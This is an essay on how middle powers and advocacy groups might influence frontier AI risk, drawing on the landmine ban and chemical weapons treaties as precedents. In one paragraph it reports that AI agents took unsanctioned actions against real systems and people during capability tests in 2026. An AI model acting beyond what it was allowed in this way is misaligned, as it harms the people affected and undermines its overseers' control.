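# How middle powers and civil-society advocates can shape risks created by a few large governments and companies

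## Who the middle powers and advocates are, and what they do not control

A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People in most other countries use these models or live with their effects. Most governments therefore face risks whose source they do not control, as do the scientists, campaigners and religious bodies who want to restrain the technology. Smaller states were in a similar position in the twentieth century, when they faced chemical, biological and nuclear arsenals that others had built. Together with campaign groups, they tried to limit those arsenals and sometimes succeeded. People disagree about whether that experience helps with AI.

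### Where the computing power and the developers are

The simplest measure of the imbalance is computing capacity ("compute"), the stock of specialised chips that developers need to train and run models. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of data from the research organisation Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, which leaves roughly 18% for everyone else. Any figure for China is rough, because many chips are smuggled in and smuggling is hard to count. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025 (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip). Its median estimate would be about a third of the country's total compute.

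An AI chip in one country often belongs to a company from another. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Countries that build their own facilities usually use American hardware. Japan's Noetra project, backed by 44 companies and organisations, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that this leaves the project exposed to American jurisdiction even if its models are Japanese.

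The developers cluster in the same two countries. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* counted 50 "notable" models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France and Canada. The count uses a list that Epoch AI curates by hand, and the totals change as Epoch adds models from earlier periods. South Korea's science ministry, which Brookings cites, later gave 59 for the United States, 35 for China and eight for South Korea for the same year, which left the ranking unchanged. Companies made more than 90% of the models in Stanford's count, with OpenAI, Google and Alibaba at the top.

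Spending is unlikely to close the gap soon. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI computing centres, backed by up to €10 billion of public money. It hopes investors will add at least €20 billion. Brookings notes that the five American companies may spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone, much of it for AI.

### Why the risks cross borders

A model acquires its dangerous abilities during training, and every product built on the model inherits them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual images of children. The developer's choices about training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce them, but the images can appear wherever the model is available. The same applies to more serious abilities, such as helping people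 make biological weapons or break into computer networks. People use AI in nearly 150 countries, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*.

Some of this has already happened. In July 2026, two frontier developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, each published accounts of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. An agent with internet access can reach a server in Nairobi as easily as one in California.

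Middle powers are also exposed because they depend on foreign AI models. In June 2026 an American export-control directive required the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A foreign hospital or ministry that relied on either model lost access to it, and its own government had no say in the decision.

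Governments that fear dangerous models want restraint at the frontier, while those that fear losing access want more AI, preferably their own. For many, access is the more pressing concern, as Schwab and colleagues acknowledge. *Capability club*, an article from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), judged that most middle powers had little interest in working together on regulation. It appeared shortly before India's AI summit of February 2026 and cited Japan's innovation-focused law and India's light-touch approach. That judgement predates the incidents of the following summer. Still, a state without a frontier developer does not necessarily want to slow frontier AI, and anyone who hopes for a coalition of such states has to persuade them first.

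### Which states count as middle powers

International-relations scholars have never agreed on what a middle power is. Some define it by population, wealth and military strength. Others reserve the term for states that mediate, build coalitions and work through international institutions, with Canada as the usual example. A newer approach is based on a state's position in a network, meaning what others must get from it.

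The choice of definition matters most for countries like Britain, France and India. Britain and France have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the UN Security Council, so a scholar may well rank them as great powers on armed strength and formal status. India has nuclear weapons and the world's largest population, so it is hard to call "middle" by size. Their behaviour is a less clear guide, since all three build coalitions on some issues and act alone on others. A composite score does not produce a natural dividing line either. Schwab and colleagues scored their sample on economic weight, defence, resources, diplomacy and other measures. The results ran from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France, with no gap wider than 0.55 between consecutive scores.

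Liu (2026) argues in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that a country's place in the AI supply chain can give it leverage far beyond its ordinary diplomatic weight. Her main example is ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines print the circuits on advanced chips. Taiwan is another example, because a single company there, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. An analyst who ranks middle powers by their place in the supply chain will therefore put the Netherlands ahead of India, and will consider Britain and France only for what they make that others cannot replace.

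For AI, Schwab and colleagues propose a cleaner test. A middle power is a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some leverage over how companies deploy their models, through its market, regional influence or rules. They treat a developer as "frontier" if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in a 2025 California law. Britain, France and India all qualify as middle powers. France and Canada are borderline cases because the French company Mistral AI and the Canadian company Cohere train general-purpose models whose estimated compute is below the threshold. Britain's status is also debatable, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though its parent company is American. The test also includes Kenya and Nigeria, which a definition limited to the most advanced economies would exclude even though both are drafting some of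 the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample.

A middle power is a state too weak to decide an issue alone but strong enough to make a difference in a coalition. On frontier AI, that means a state other than the United States and China that hosts no leading developer. The European Union is not a state, but it belongs in the same group because it legislates for a very large market. A great power is a state whose refusal to take part can make an agreement mostly ineffective. On frontier AI, the great powers are the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty built around these two states. They would be the initial members of the council that governs the agreement, and other states may join the council later if they have significant power or specific leverage over AI development.

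### What a state can do, and what an advocate can do

Civil-society advocates are people and organisations who campaign on a risk without holding public office. They include non-governmental organisations, scientists, survivors of disasters, religious groups and employees of the companies involved.

A state has three powers that advocates lack. It votes when governments negotiate. It makes law for its own territory, so it can ban a use of AI or set conditions for selling a model there. It is also a large customer, through bodies such as a health service or defence ministry, and can write safety terms into its contracts. But a middle power cannot regulate the development that gives a model its abilities. It must govern models from companies that, in the words of Schwab and colleagues, "it cannot license or tax".

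An advocacy group can investigate what a company or an army does, publicise the findings, and shame those responsible until they lose votes, customers or staff over it. It can also give a small foreign ministry expertise and draft text, which the ministry may present in negotiations as its own. But governments make the decisions. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) found that even in AI forums that describe themselves as open to all "stakeholders", including companies and campaigners, states still decide what goes on the agenda, what the text commits them to and how they carry it out.

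AI development is hard for outside groups to investigate. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training data for several of their largest systems. An outside group can test a finished model, but to learn what happened inside the company, it depends on leaks, employees, or a government that can compel disclosure. Campaigners therefore need states for their power to compel disclosure as well as for their votes.

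### How treaties and votes work

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and joining usually takes two steps. A government first signs the treaty, which shows that it intends to join and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. After getting whatever approval its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament, it then ratifies the treaty, which means it formally accepts the obligations.

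A treaty enters into force, and so binds the states that have ratified it, once it meets a condition in its text. That condition can determine which states are able to block the treaty. The 1997 landmine ban needed 40 ratifications, from any states. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, including the United States and China, and it has still not entered into force.

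A state that does not join a treaty is a non-party and has no legal duties under it, but the treaty may still influence it. A norm is a shared standard of acceptable conduct, and violating one can harm a state that never accepted it in law. Stigma is harm to the reputation of a government, manufacturer or bank for using, making or financing something that people widely regard as unacceptable. Verification means checking, by agreed methods such as inspections, that parties to the treaty do what they promised.

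Before any of this, negotiators must adopt a text, and the voting procedure limits which texts they can adopt. Under a consensus rule, any participating state can block a decision by objecting. This rule applies in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN framework in which governments have debated autonomous weapons. Under majority voting, no single state can block a text, but an outvoted state can decline to join the resulting agreement. The UN General Assembly gives each member one vote and can pass a resolution over the objections of the great powers, but its resolutions generally do not oblige states to act. The Security Council can issue binding decisions, but any of its five permanent members can veto a substantive resolution. Those members are the two AI great powers (the United States and China), two AI middle powers (Britain and France), and Russia.

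### Four views and the questions that divide them

Some advocates and governments want willing states to write a prohibition without waiting for the United States or China. They expect the new norm to stigmatize those who stay outside it and make refusing to join steadily harder.

Others reply that an agreement without the two great powers would not change frontier development. They want smaller states to draft texts, develop verification and host talks, so that the great powers have a workable agreement to sign once they are willing.

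Supporters of economic leverage want refusal to cost money as well as damage reputations. Governments of large markets can set market-access conditions, which let companies sell there only if they meet stated requirements. A country that holds a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain that others cannot soon replace, can threaten to withhold what it makes.

Sceptics think middle powers cannot steer frontier AI development at all. The analyst Anton Leicht, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, argues that international instruments cannot bind an American government that treats control of domestic AI development as a strategic imperative. On this view, middle powers can do useful work only at home, by governing how people and firms deploy AI and preparing for the disruption it brings.

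People who hold these views disagree about values less than one might expect. They part mostly on five questions, and evidence bears on each of them:

1. Do norms reach outsiders? If a treaty changes nothing for the states that reject it, there is little point in writing one without the great powers.
2. When one state can block a forum, should the rest leave? Those who go can write a stronger text, but they may lose the very states whose conduct worries them.
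3. What do forums that great powers dominate yield to smaller states? A seat in the room may bring real influence over an agreement, or only a share in a vague communiqué.
4. Can advocates move companies directly? If they can, a hostile or indifferent government matters less.
5. Does frontier AI resemble the weapons that states have managed to restrain? The case for copying the older campaigns depends on it, and the resemblance is closer for some uses of AI than for the technology as a whole.

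## The case for making new norms without the great powers

Supporters of a prohibition that leaves out the great powers have to show that smaller states can finish a treaty over those powers' objections, and that the treaty can influence governments that never joined it. Their best precedent is the campaign against anti-personnel landmines. When it began in October 1992, every government treated these mines as lawful weapons. In December 1997, 122 governments signed a treaty banning the mines' use, production, stockpiling and transfer. The United States, Russia and China did not sign.

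An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge that goes off when someone steps on or disturbs it. Armies traditionally laid these mines to protect positions or steer an enemy into their fire, so most of the casualties were soldiers. This pattern changed with the Vietnam War, according to *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (Rutherford, 2000). From then on, poorly trained forces increasingly used cheap mines, often where many civilians lived.

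### Evidence from hospitals and minefields

The International Committee of the Red Cross raised the problem about twenty years before the campaign. According to Erickson's *Changing History?*, a meeting the committee held in 1973 concluded that some uses of the mines caused injuries far worse than needed to put a soldier out of action. Governments discussed the question in 1974 and 1976. Sweden and other small states wanted a ban, but some governments thought it would be enough for mines to self-destruct after a time, and the major powers blamed irresponsible armies and guerrilla groups rather than the weapon. The talks led in 1980 to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which prohibited indiscriminate use of mines but left the weapon itself legal.

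In the 1970s the critics could not show how much harm the mines did. Erickson dates the evidence to the 1980s, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and after Western aid organisations gained access to areas affected by the American war in Vietnam. Surgeons supplied part of it. Rutherford cites a 1988 paper on 200 people wounded in the Afghan war and a 1992 study of how much blood Red Cross hospitals needed to treat war injuries. Such records had legal as well as emotional weight because the laws of war already forbade weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike soldiers and civilians without distinction. A surgeon's case notes could therefore be evidence that mines broke existing rules.

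Refugee agencies, children's charities and medical groups all had to reorganise their programmes around mined land, according to Williams (1999), in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*. She writes that these groups and the deminers concluded that they could not get rid of the landmine problem without getting rid of the weapon. Williams coordinated the campaign, so hers is a participant's account.

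The evidence on the injuries mines cause was much better than the evidence on how many mines there were. The US State Department estimated 80 to 110 million mines in 1994 and 59 to 69 million in 1998, while a United Nations demining expert thought there might be more than 200 million. Rutherford counts shocking statistics among the campaigners' main tools for getting attention. Articles in the American press challenged the totals in 1998, after most governments had signed the mine ban treaty.

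Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines: Handicap International from France, Medico International from Germany, the Mines Advisory Group from Britain, and Human Rights Watch, Physicians for Human Rights and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation from the United States. Erickson notes that none came from the traditional disarmament community. The campaign had no secretariat or central office. Its members met regularly to agree on strategy, and each national group then worked in whatever way suited its country. In Japan, for example, the Association to Aid Refugees published a picture book about mines that sold over 200,000 copies. By 1999 the coalition had grown to more than 1,200 organisations in 80 countries.

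*Activists beyond Borders* (1998), by the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, describes how such a network gets around an unresponsive government, a process it calls the boomerang pattern. A local group that cannot influence its own government sends information to allies abroad. The allies lobby their own governments or an international organisation, and these then put pressure on the first government.

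The landmine campaign fits the pattern loosely. Cambodian villagers had no vote in the countries that manufactured mines, but the foreign charities that fitted their artificial limbs could reach ministers and newspapers there. Advocates in rich countries also sought each other's help. In January 1993 Patrick Leahy, an American senator who wanted to restrict mines, wrote to Handicap International to encourage the French government to call for a review of the 1980 rules. He wanted France to act because his own defence department resisted restrictions. The fit is loose because the target in the original model is usually a government that mistreats its own citizens, while the landmine campaign had to persuade dozens of governments, most of which had nothing against the villagers and wanted to keep a weapon.

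### Making governments justify the weapon

Campaigners also shifted the debate from security to humanitarian harm. Governments that saw mines mainly as a security issue preferred to discuss them in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that negotiates arms treaties by consensus. There, the main question is what an army would lose by giving up the weapon, and soldiers are the natural experts. Because the campaign presented mines as mainly a humanitarian disaster, a surgeon or an amputee could speak with as much authority as a general, and a foreign minister could take up the issue without claiming to know better than the army how to defend a border.

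The military value of landmines was still in dispute, so in March 1996 the Red Cross published *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, a study of how armies had used the mines and how well they had worked. It concluded that their limited military value did not justify the harm they did to civilians. Retired officers publicly supported the campaign and called the mines unreliable. This mattered a great deal in the argument with defence ministries, because a minister told only that mines were cruel could reply that they also saved his soldiers' lives, and the study cast doubt on that reply.

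Richard Price's *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) argues that the campaign against landmines shifted the burden of proof. Normally a state may keep a lawful weapon without saying why, and whoever wants to abolish it has to make the case. The campaigners linked mines to rules that states already accepted, such as the protection of civilians, which Price calls grafting. They then demanded that each government explain publicly why it still needed mines. Once a government answers, critics can test its reasons, and an official who lacks good ones has a problem with his own parliament and press.

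The American government, for example, said that it needed mines to defend South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, treat that explanation as evidence that the norm against mines already existed, because otherwise the government would have had no reason to explain itself. The United States also wanted to keep "mixed" systems, which scatter anti-personnel mines among anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers from clearing them. In the title of a September 1997 press release, the American branch of the campaign asked when an anti-personnel mine is not a mine, and answered "When It Is American".

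In March 1995 Belgium became the first state to ban the mines by statute. A law in one small country removes few mines, but it added to the pressure on other governments by giving campaigners an example to cite. A minister in a neighbouring country could no longer say that no responsible NATO member would accept a total ban.

### Leaving the consensus rule behind

The review of the 1980 convention, which campaigners had wanted, opened in Vienna in September 1995. It broke up in October without agreement, resumed in Geneva in January, and ended there on 3 May 1996. The participants worked by consensus, and on the last day Reuters reported that the deal would go ahead because Pakistan had backed down. The conference tightened the rules on mines, but Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, recall widespread dismay when it closed because the new rules fell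 far short of a prohibition. Both men worked for the Red Cross and belonged to its delegation at the later treaty talks.

By then some governments had started to organise separately. The campaign had asked those that favoured a ban to identify themselves as a bloc, and several met its representatives in Geneva in the spring of 1996. Williams remembers the first meetings as tentative. Some campaigners feared that the governments would take over the effort to weaken it. Werner Ehrlich, an Austrian delegate to the review conference, had grown so frustrated with the proceedings that in April he informally drafted his own treaty for a complete ban. On the day the conference closed, Canada offered to host a strategy meeting for pro-ban states that autumn.

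The meeting took place in Ottawa in October 1996. *The Impact of Transnational Civil Society* (Florini 1998) reports that the organisers expected 25 governments and 75 came. Maresca (2009) counts 50 active supporters. The figures are compatible because other governments attended only as observers. On 5 October the conference adopted a declaration committing the participants to work for a ban treaty at the earliest possible date.

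Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, then surprised his guests in his closing speech by inviting every government to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a finished treaty. According to Williams, even the states that sincerely wanted a ban were horrified. But they had just publicly called for one as soon as possible, and they would have found it awkward to explain why the following year was too soon. The president of the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General both backed Axworthy.

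The international lawyer Casey-Maslen attributes Canada's decision to the consensus rule. Axworthy and his staff had concluded that the rule would defeat any attempt at a ban in the UN disarmament forums. Outside those forums, the hosts could choose the rules and invite states on the understanding that the subject was a total ban. A government that opposed a ban could stay away or observe, but it could not stop the others.

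Canada coordinated a core group of small states together with the campaign and the Red Cross. Austria supplied the draft text and hosted the first discussion of it in Vienna in February 1997. Representatives of 111 countries attended, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Anti-Personnel Mines around the World*. Another conference followed in Brussels in June, and Norway hosted the formal negotiations in Oslo in September. The United States had tried and failed to move the subject to the Conference on Disarmament, where it had more control over the outcome. The United States and Russia attended the meetings before Oslo as observers, while China stayed away.

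Several states that had made or used mines came to support the treaty in these months. South Africa had been Africa's main arms producer and had used mines extensively in neighbouring countries, so the support of Nelson Mandela's government carried particular weight with other African states. Britain's Labour government, elected in May 1997, announced within weeks that it would give up the mines by 2005. France also decided to support the treaty in the middle of the year.

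### Oslo and the American exceptions

Campaigners went to Oslo afraid that hostile delegations would cripple the draft with one large amendment or wear it down with many small ones, according to a campaigner's recollection from Human Rights Watch. The conference rules let delegates settle disputed points by majority vote, which changed the incentives even when nobody called a vote. A government that wanted a loophole could not get one by holding out. It had to persuade most of the delegations, and most of them had come for a complete ban. Campaigners also sat in on the negotiations, so they would have seen any delegation retreat from its public position.

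The United States arrived with five demands, which it presented as a single package for the others to accept or reject. It wanted an exception for mines in Korea, a delay before the treaty took effect, a change to the definition of an anti-personnel mine, stricter verification, and the right to withdraw in a national emergency.

There were serious arguments for and against making concessions to the United States. If the strongest military power in the world had joined, the treaty would have covered its stockpile, and Russia and China would have found it harder to dismiss the treaty as a gesture by countries with little to lose. But an exception for Korea would have invited every government with a dangerous border to ask for one too. India and Pakistan both cited their security when they refused to sign, and Russia cited its borders and nuclear plants. Changing the definition was arguably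 worse, because it could have permitted the same weapon under another name. Supporters of a ban thought a clear rule would do more, even without the United States, than a weak rule that it accepted. The organisers made no concessions, and the American government did not sign.

Delegations from 89 states adopted the text, which Human Rights Watch says had grown stronger over the three weeks. Besides the ban, it contained duties to clear mines, teach people about the danger and, for the first time in a treaty of this kind, help victims.

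Two events outside the negotiations also helped. Princess Diana, the campaign's most famous supporter, died the day before the Oslo conference opened, and in October the Nobel Committee awarded the Peace Prize to the campaign and to Williams. Human Rights Watch recalls that campaigners who had been meeting junior embassy staff were suddenly meeting ministers and heads of state. Before the prize, most of them had hoped only that the 89 states from Oslo would sign in December. Some governments were already moving towards a ban, so the prize probably does not explain all the signatures beyond those 89, but the campaign could not have planned on winning it.

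### How many governments signed

Accounts differ on how many governments signed the mine ban treaty in Ottawa at the beginning of December 1997. Human Rights Watch, Florini, Erickson, *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty* (2009) and the website of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2017) all give 122. Williams gives 121. Rutherford writes that 122 states joined Belgium, which makes 123. Finnemore and Sikkink give 124 and say that these states "ratified" the treaty, which nearly all of them had yet to do.

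By the best count, 122 governments, roughly two-thirds of the world's total, signed the treaty within fourteen months of Axworthy's invitation. Later counts are higher because the treaty stayed open for signature until it entered into force in March 1999. The totals of 135 and 138 that Williams and Rutherford give for 1999 and 2000 probably also include states that joined after that date without signing first.

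### Why a treaty might influence states that reject it

A large number of signatures does not by itself put pressure on those who don't sign. Finnemore and Sikkink's theory of the "norm life cycle" is the best-known explanation of how that pressure arises. They divide the life of a successful norm into three stages, each with different people and motives.

1. Norm emergence. Individuals and organisations with strong views, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade a first group of governments. They usually need an organisation to work through, and they have to compete with older ideas of what is proper.
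2. Norm cascade. Once enough governments have accepted the norm, others follow quickly, including some that face little pressure at home. They want to look legitimate to other states and to their own citizens, to belong to the group, and to think well of themselves.
3. Internalisation. People take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Few governments today argue about whether women should vote.

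A tipping point separates a norm's emergence from its cascade, when it spreads quickly between countries. By 1930, more than eighty years after the first American women's rights convention in 1848, twenty countries had given women the vote. Some 48 more did so over the next twenty years. Twenty was about a third of the countries that existed in 1930, and Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely tips before a third of all countries accept it. They date the tipping point for landmines to May 1997, when sixty countries supported a ban.

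The landmine figures show an acceleration. The number of supporters rose by only about ten between October 1996 and May 1997, then roughly doubled by December. But Axworthy had set a deadline for the end of the year, and governments tend to decide as a deadline approaches, whether or not a third of their peers have gone first. The counts also measure different things, since supporting a ban commits a government to less than signing one does. Finnemore and Sikkink say that scholars have no theory of why tipping happens and cannot predict where it will. The one-third figure therefore describes a pattern in past cases, and a coalition that has reached it cannot assume that other governments will follow.

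Which states join also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if a norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, or if other governments look to it for moral reasons. Britain and France were critical because they produced landmines, and South Africa mainly because of Mandela. By the same definition, the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan were also critical, and none of them signed. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that a cascade needs some critical states but not all of them. The number of countries that signed the landmine ban supports this, but it doesn't show whether a ban can achieve its purpose while the largest armies remain outside it.

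Adam Bower takes up that problem in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017). He argues that a treaty adds to shared opinion a precise definition of the prohibited conduct, regular meetings of its members, and a common standard for judging what anyone does, including states outside the treaty. Because the members are also the outsiders' allies, trading partners and hosts, a non-party that uses the weapon has to deal with governments that have made it illegal and defend its conduct in terms they have set. Bower argues that a group of smaller states can, without the great powers' consent, make open defiance harder, though he does not claim that this makes the great powers obey.

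By December 1997 there was some evidence for the early part of this process. The governments that refused to sign gave specific reasons, such as Korea or a disputed border, rather than simply asserting a right to use any weapon they liked. Florini adds that the United States, Russia and China agreed to cooperate on clearing mines and rehabilitating victims. But giving reasons commits a government to little, and it can pay for mine clearance abroad while keeping its own stockpile. Only these governments' conduct in the following decades could show whether the norm restrained them.

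### Advocates or the end of the Cold War

A simpler explanation for the treaty is that the Cold War ended. The campaign started less than a year after the Soviet Union collapsed. During the Cold War, the two superpowers set the arms-control agenda and focused it on nuclear weapons, and their allies mostly went along. Attempts to restrict mines failed under those conditions in the 1970s but succeeded once the Cold War was over. If this fully explains the treaty, the campaigners were lucky in their timing, and later advocates cannot expect the same result by copying their methods.

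Much of this is true, and people on the campaigners' side accept it. Williams lists the changed world situation first among the reasons for success. Florini also mentions it, and adds that the spread of democracy in the early 1990s made it easier for citizens' groups to organise. The signatures also support this view. On Rutherford's list, the United States and Turkey were the only NATO members that did not sign, and Russia was the only former member of the Warsaw Pact that did not. It is hard to imagine Poland and Canada each defying its superpower ally over a weapon in 1975.

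Erickson replies that the end of the Cold War created an opportunity but does not explain who used it or for what. Governments in the early 1990s were unsure what the main threats were and who would lead, which gave small states and campaigners unusual freedom. They still had to choose landmines from many possible causes, collect the evidence, find allies in foreign ministries and invent a way around the consensus rule.

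The failed review conference is good evidence for her view. It ended in Geneva in May 1996, more than four years after the Soviet collapse, so both it and the Oslo negotiation the following year took place after the Cold War. Many of the same governments discussed the same weapon at both meetings, but only Oslo produced a ban. By then, the forum, its voting rule, the deadline and the number of governments that the campaign had won over had all changed. The end of the Cold War cannot explain the different outcomes, although it may well have been necessary for either meeting to get as far as it did.

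Technology is a weaker alternative explanation for the campaign's success. Florini calls e-mail the key to the campaign and quotes participants who thought it would have been impossible five years earlier. Williams, who ran the campaign, disagrees. She says members relied on fax and telephone in the early years, did not fully switch to e-mail until well into 1996, and depended mostly on face-to-face meetings to cooperate with governments. By the time they had fully switched, the group of pro-ban governments already existed.

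The strongest remaining objection is that mines were a fairly easy weapon to campaign against. Erickson observes that the big military powers seemed disinclined to block the treaty actively, partly because it was popular and partly because mines had little strategic value overall. Florini points out that mines lie forgotten for years and then kill a child, which makes it easier to campaign against them. She still concludes that the campaign may well be a model for others, and thinks its lessons apply to the human rights and environmental movements too. Keck and Sikkink's research supports the objection, because they found that cross-border campaigns do best when they concern bodily harm to innocent people and the chain from cause to injury is short. Price's work on chemical weapons offers a partial answer. He argues that these are no more terrible than other weapons, and that people came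 to see them as uniquely repugnant through a long political effort. Perhaps campaigners also created the revulsion against mines.

The ban on anti-personnel mines was easier to build because so many armies could do without them. Rutherford concludes only that advocates can help create legal prohibitions on weapons that cause humanitarian harm and have dubious military utility. Anti-personnel mines met both conditions for most of the 122 governments that signed, but the American planners responsible for Korea considered them militarily useful.

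## The case for doing the work that lets great powers agree

Where the great powers value a technology more than they valued landmines, some advocates want smaller states to help the rivals reach an agreement rather than go ahead without them. Two hostile governments find it hard to draft a treaty together because each looks for a trick in the other's wording. Neither trusts the other's inspectors to report honestly, either. A third country or a group of scientists may be able to do both the drafting and the inspecting. Supporters of this view cite the treaties on chemical and biological weapons and the monitoring of nuclear tests. The great powers eventually signed those treaties, but they had reasons of their own, so it is harder than in the landmine case to tell what the outsiders contributed.

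### A ban on using gas but not on making it

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war. McCormack's *Some Australian Efforts to Promote Chemical Weapons Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* points out that the protocol did not cover producing, testing or stockpiling them. Many governments also joined on the condition that they could use gas against an enemy that used it first or had not joined. In practice the protocol was a promise not to use gas first, and it had no inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union both built up large stockpiles.

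In November 1983 Iran complained that Iraq was using chemical weapons against its soldiers. The UN Secretary-General sent a team of specialists from Australia, Sweden, Switzerland and Spain, who found conclusive evidence of mustard gas in 1984. McCormack thinks the Secretary-General chose these countries because they had expert chemists and both Iran and Iraq could accept them as neutral. The finding did not stop the attacks. Red Cross representatives estimated that Iraqi gas killed as many as 5,000 civilians in the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988.

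After the first UN investigation, news reports suggested that Iraq had bought chemicals and equipment from Western companies. Australia and other exporting countries restricted sales, but their rules differed, and some importers were already looking for ways to evade them. Australia therefore proposed a meeting, and 15 exporting countries came to its embassy in Brussels in June 1985. They became the Australia Group, which has no treaty or written agreement. Its members agree on a list of chemicals that have peaceful uses but can also be made into weapons, and each member controls exports under its own law. By the early 1990s the list had 54 entries.

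The group made chemical weapons harder to acquire but could not stop a determined government from getting them. McCormack cites the British researcher Julian Perry Robinson, who thought the controls had encouraged new suppliers in Asia and Latin America. Those suppliers charged more and could not deliver the same quantities. The group's members described it as a way to slow the spread of chemical weapons until a full ban took effect.

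### Australia's compromise text

Governments were negotiating that full ban in the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that the landmine campaigners later avoided. Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40* says that technical problems held up the talks in the 1980s. One was how to distinguish chemicals meant for weapons from those meant for ordinary industry. Thiodiglycol is used to make both ballpoint-pen ink and mustard gas. To check that a factory was making only ink, inspectors would have to go inside, and its owners might lose trade secrets.

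Australia noticed that hardly anyone had consulted the factory owners. In September 1989 it brought governments and chemical companies from 66 countries to a conference in Canberra. According to McCormack, it was the first time industry representatives from all the main producing and exporting countries had met to discuss how the treaty would work. Many promised to support the treaty, and companies stayed in close touch with the negotiators afterwards. In 1991 Australia invited chemists from its region to Melbourne, where they carried out a trial inspection of a chemical plant.

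The diplomats were still stuck. Their working draft ran to at least 220 pages, and about a fifth of it was in square brackets or footnotes, which mark wording that delegations have not agreed on. They discussed each disputed point separately, so a delegation could not, for example, give way on factory inspections in exchange for what it wanted on old stocks abandoned in other countries.

On 19 March 1992 Gareth Evans, Australia's foreign minister, presented a complete draft of the Chemical Weapons Convention. His officials had consulted governments in their capitals, then kept all the agreed wording and written a compromise for every disputed point. They left some procedures for a later commission to settle. Each delegation could see what it would gain in return for what it gave up. Evans was careful to say that the text did not replace the official draft, which the other delegations had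 spent years on. Twenty-three members praised the Australian text, and the German chairman of the talks, Adolf von Wagner, drew heavily on it for his own draft. An explanatory note from the Conference on Disarmament (1992) that June described his draft as an "overall compromise package". The conference adopted the treaty in September, and 130 states signed it in Paris in January 1993.

Scientists outside government also had access to the negotiators. In February 1992, Perry Robinson and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson wrote to the Australian delegation about tear gas and similar agents, which the treaty had to address. The delegation replied that April, apologising for the delay and blaming it on "a certain Senator Evans and his initiative" (Australian Delegation to the Conference on Disarmament, 1992).

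McCormack says the negotiations clearly would not have finished in 1992 without Australia. But according to Pearls and Irritations, he was on the team that worked on the text, and his article thanks two of his colleagues from that team. Evans (1993) also said the strategy had worked. They may be right about the date, but the two largest possessors of chemical weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union, had already agreed in 1990 to stop producing them and destroy most of their stocks. In 1991, President George H. W. Bush also gave up his demand to keep a small reserve. Australia found terms for governments that mostly wanted a treaty, and the same text probably would not have succeeded in 1982.

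McCormack also discusses the cynical view that Australia, with no chemical weapons to destroy and not much of a chemical industry to protect, could look like a good international citizen without giving up much. He answers that it had a real interest in keeping the weapons out of its region, and that a country far from Europe could look beyond the East-West dispute. But the cynics' point also helps explain why the initiative worked, since other governments could more easily accept a compromise from a country with so little to gain from any particular clause.

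### Inspections, and a price for staying outside

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have. Members must declare their stocks and the industrial sites that handle listed chemicals, and an international organisation in The Hague inspects them. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site on the other's territory at short notice. The accused government cannot refuse, though it can limit what the inspectors see to protect unrelated secrets. No government asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

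The convention also restricts trade with non-parties. It sorts chemicals into three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them:

| Schedule | Typical contents | Rule for trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons such as sarin, with almost no peaceful use | No trade |
| 2 | Ingredients with some industrial use, such as thiodiglycol | No trade from April 2000 |
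| 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene | Exports only if the buying government certifies a peaceful use |

These limits make it harder for an outsider to buy the ingredients of a weapon. They also take legitimate business away from countries that stay out, even those that never wanted chemical weapons.

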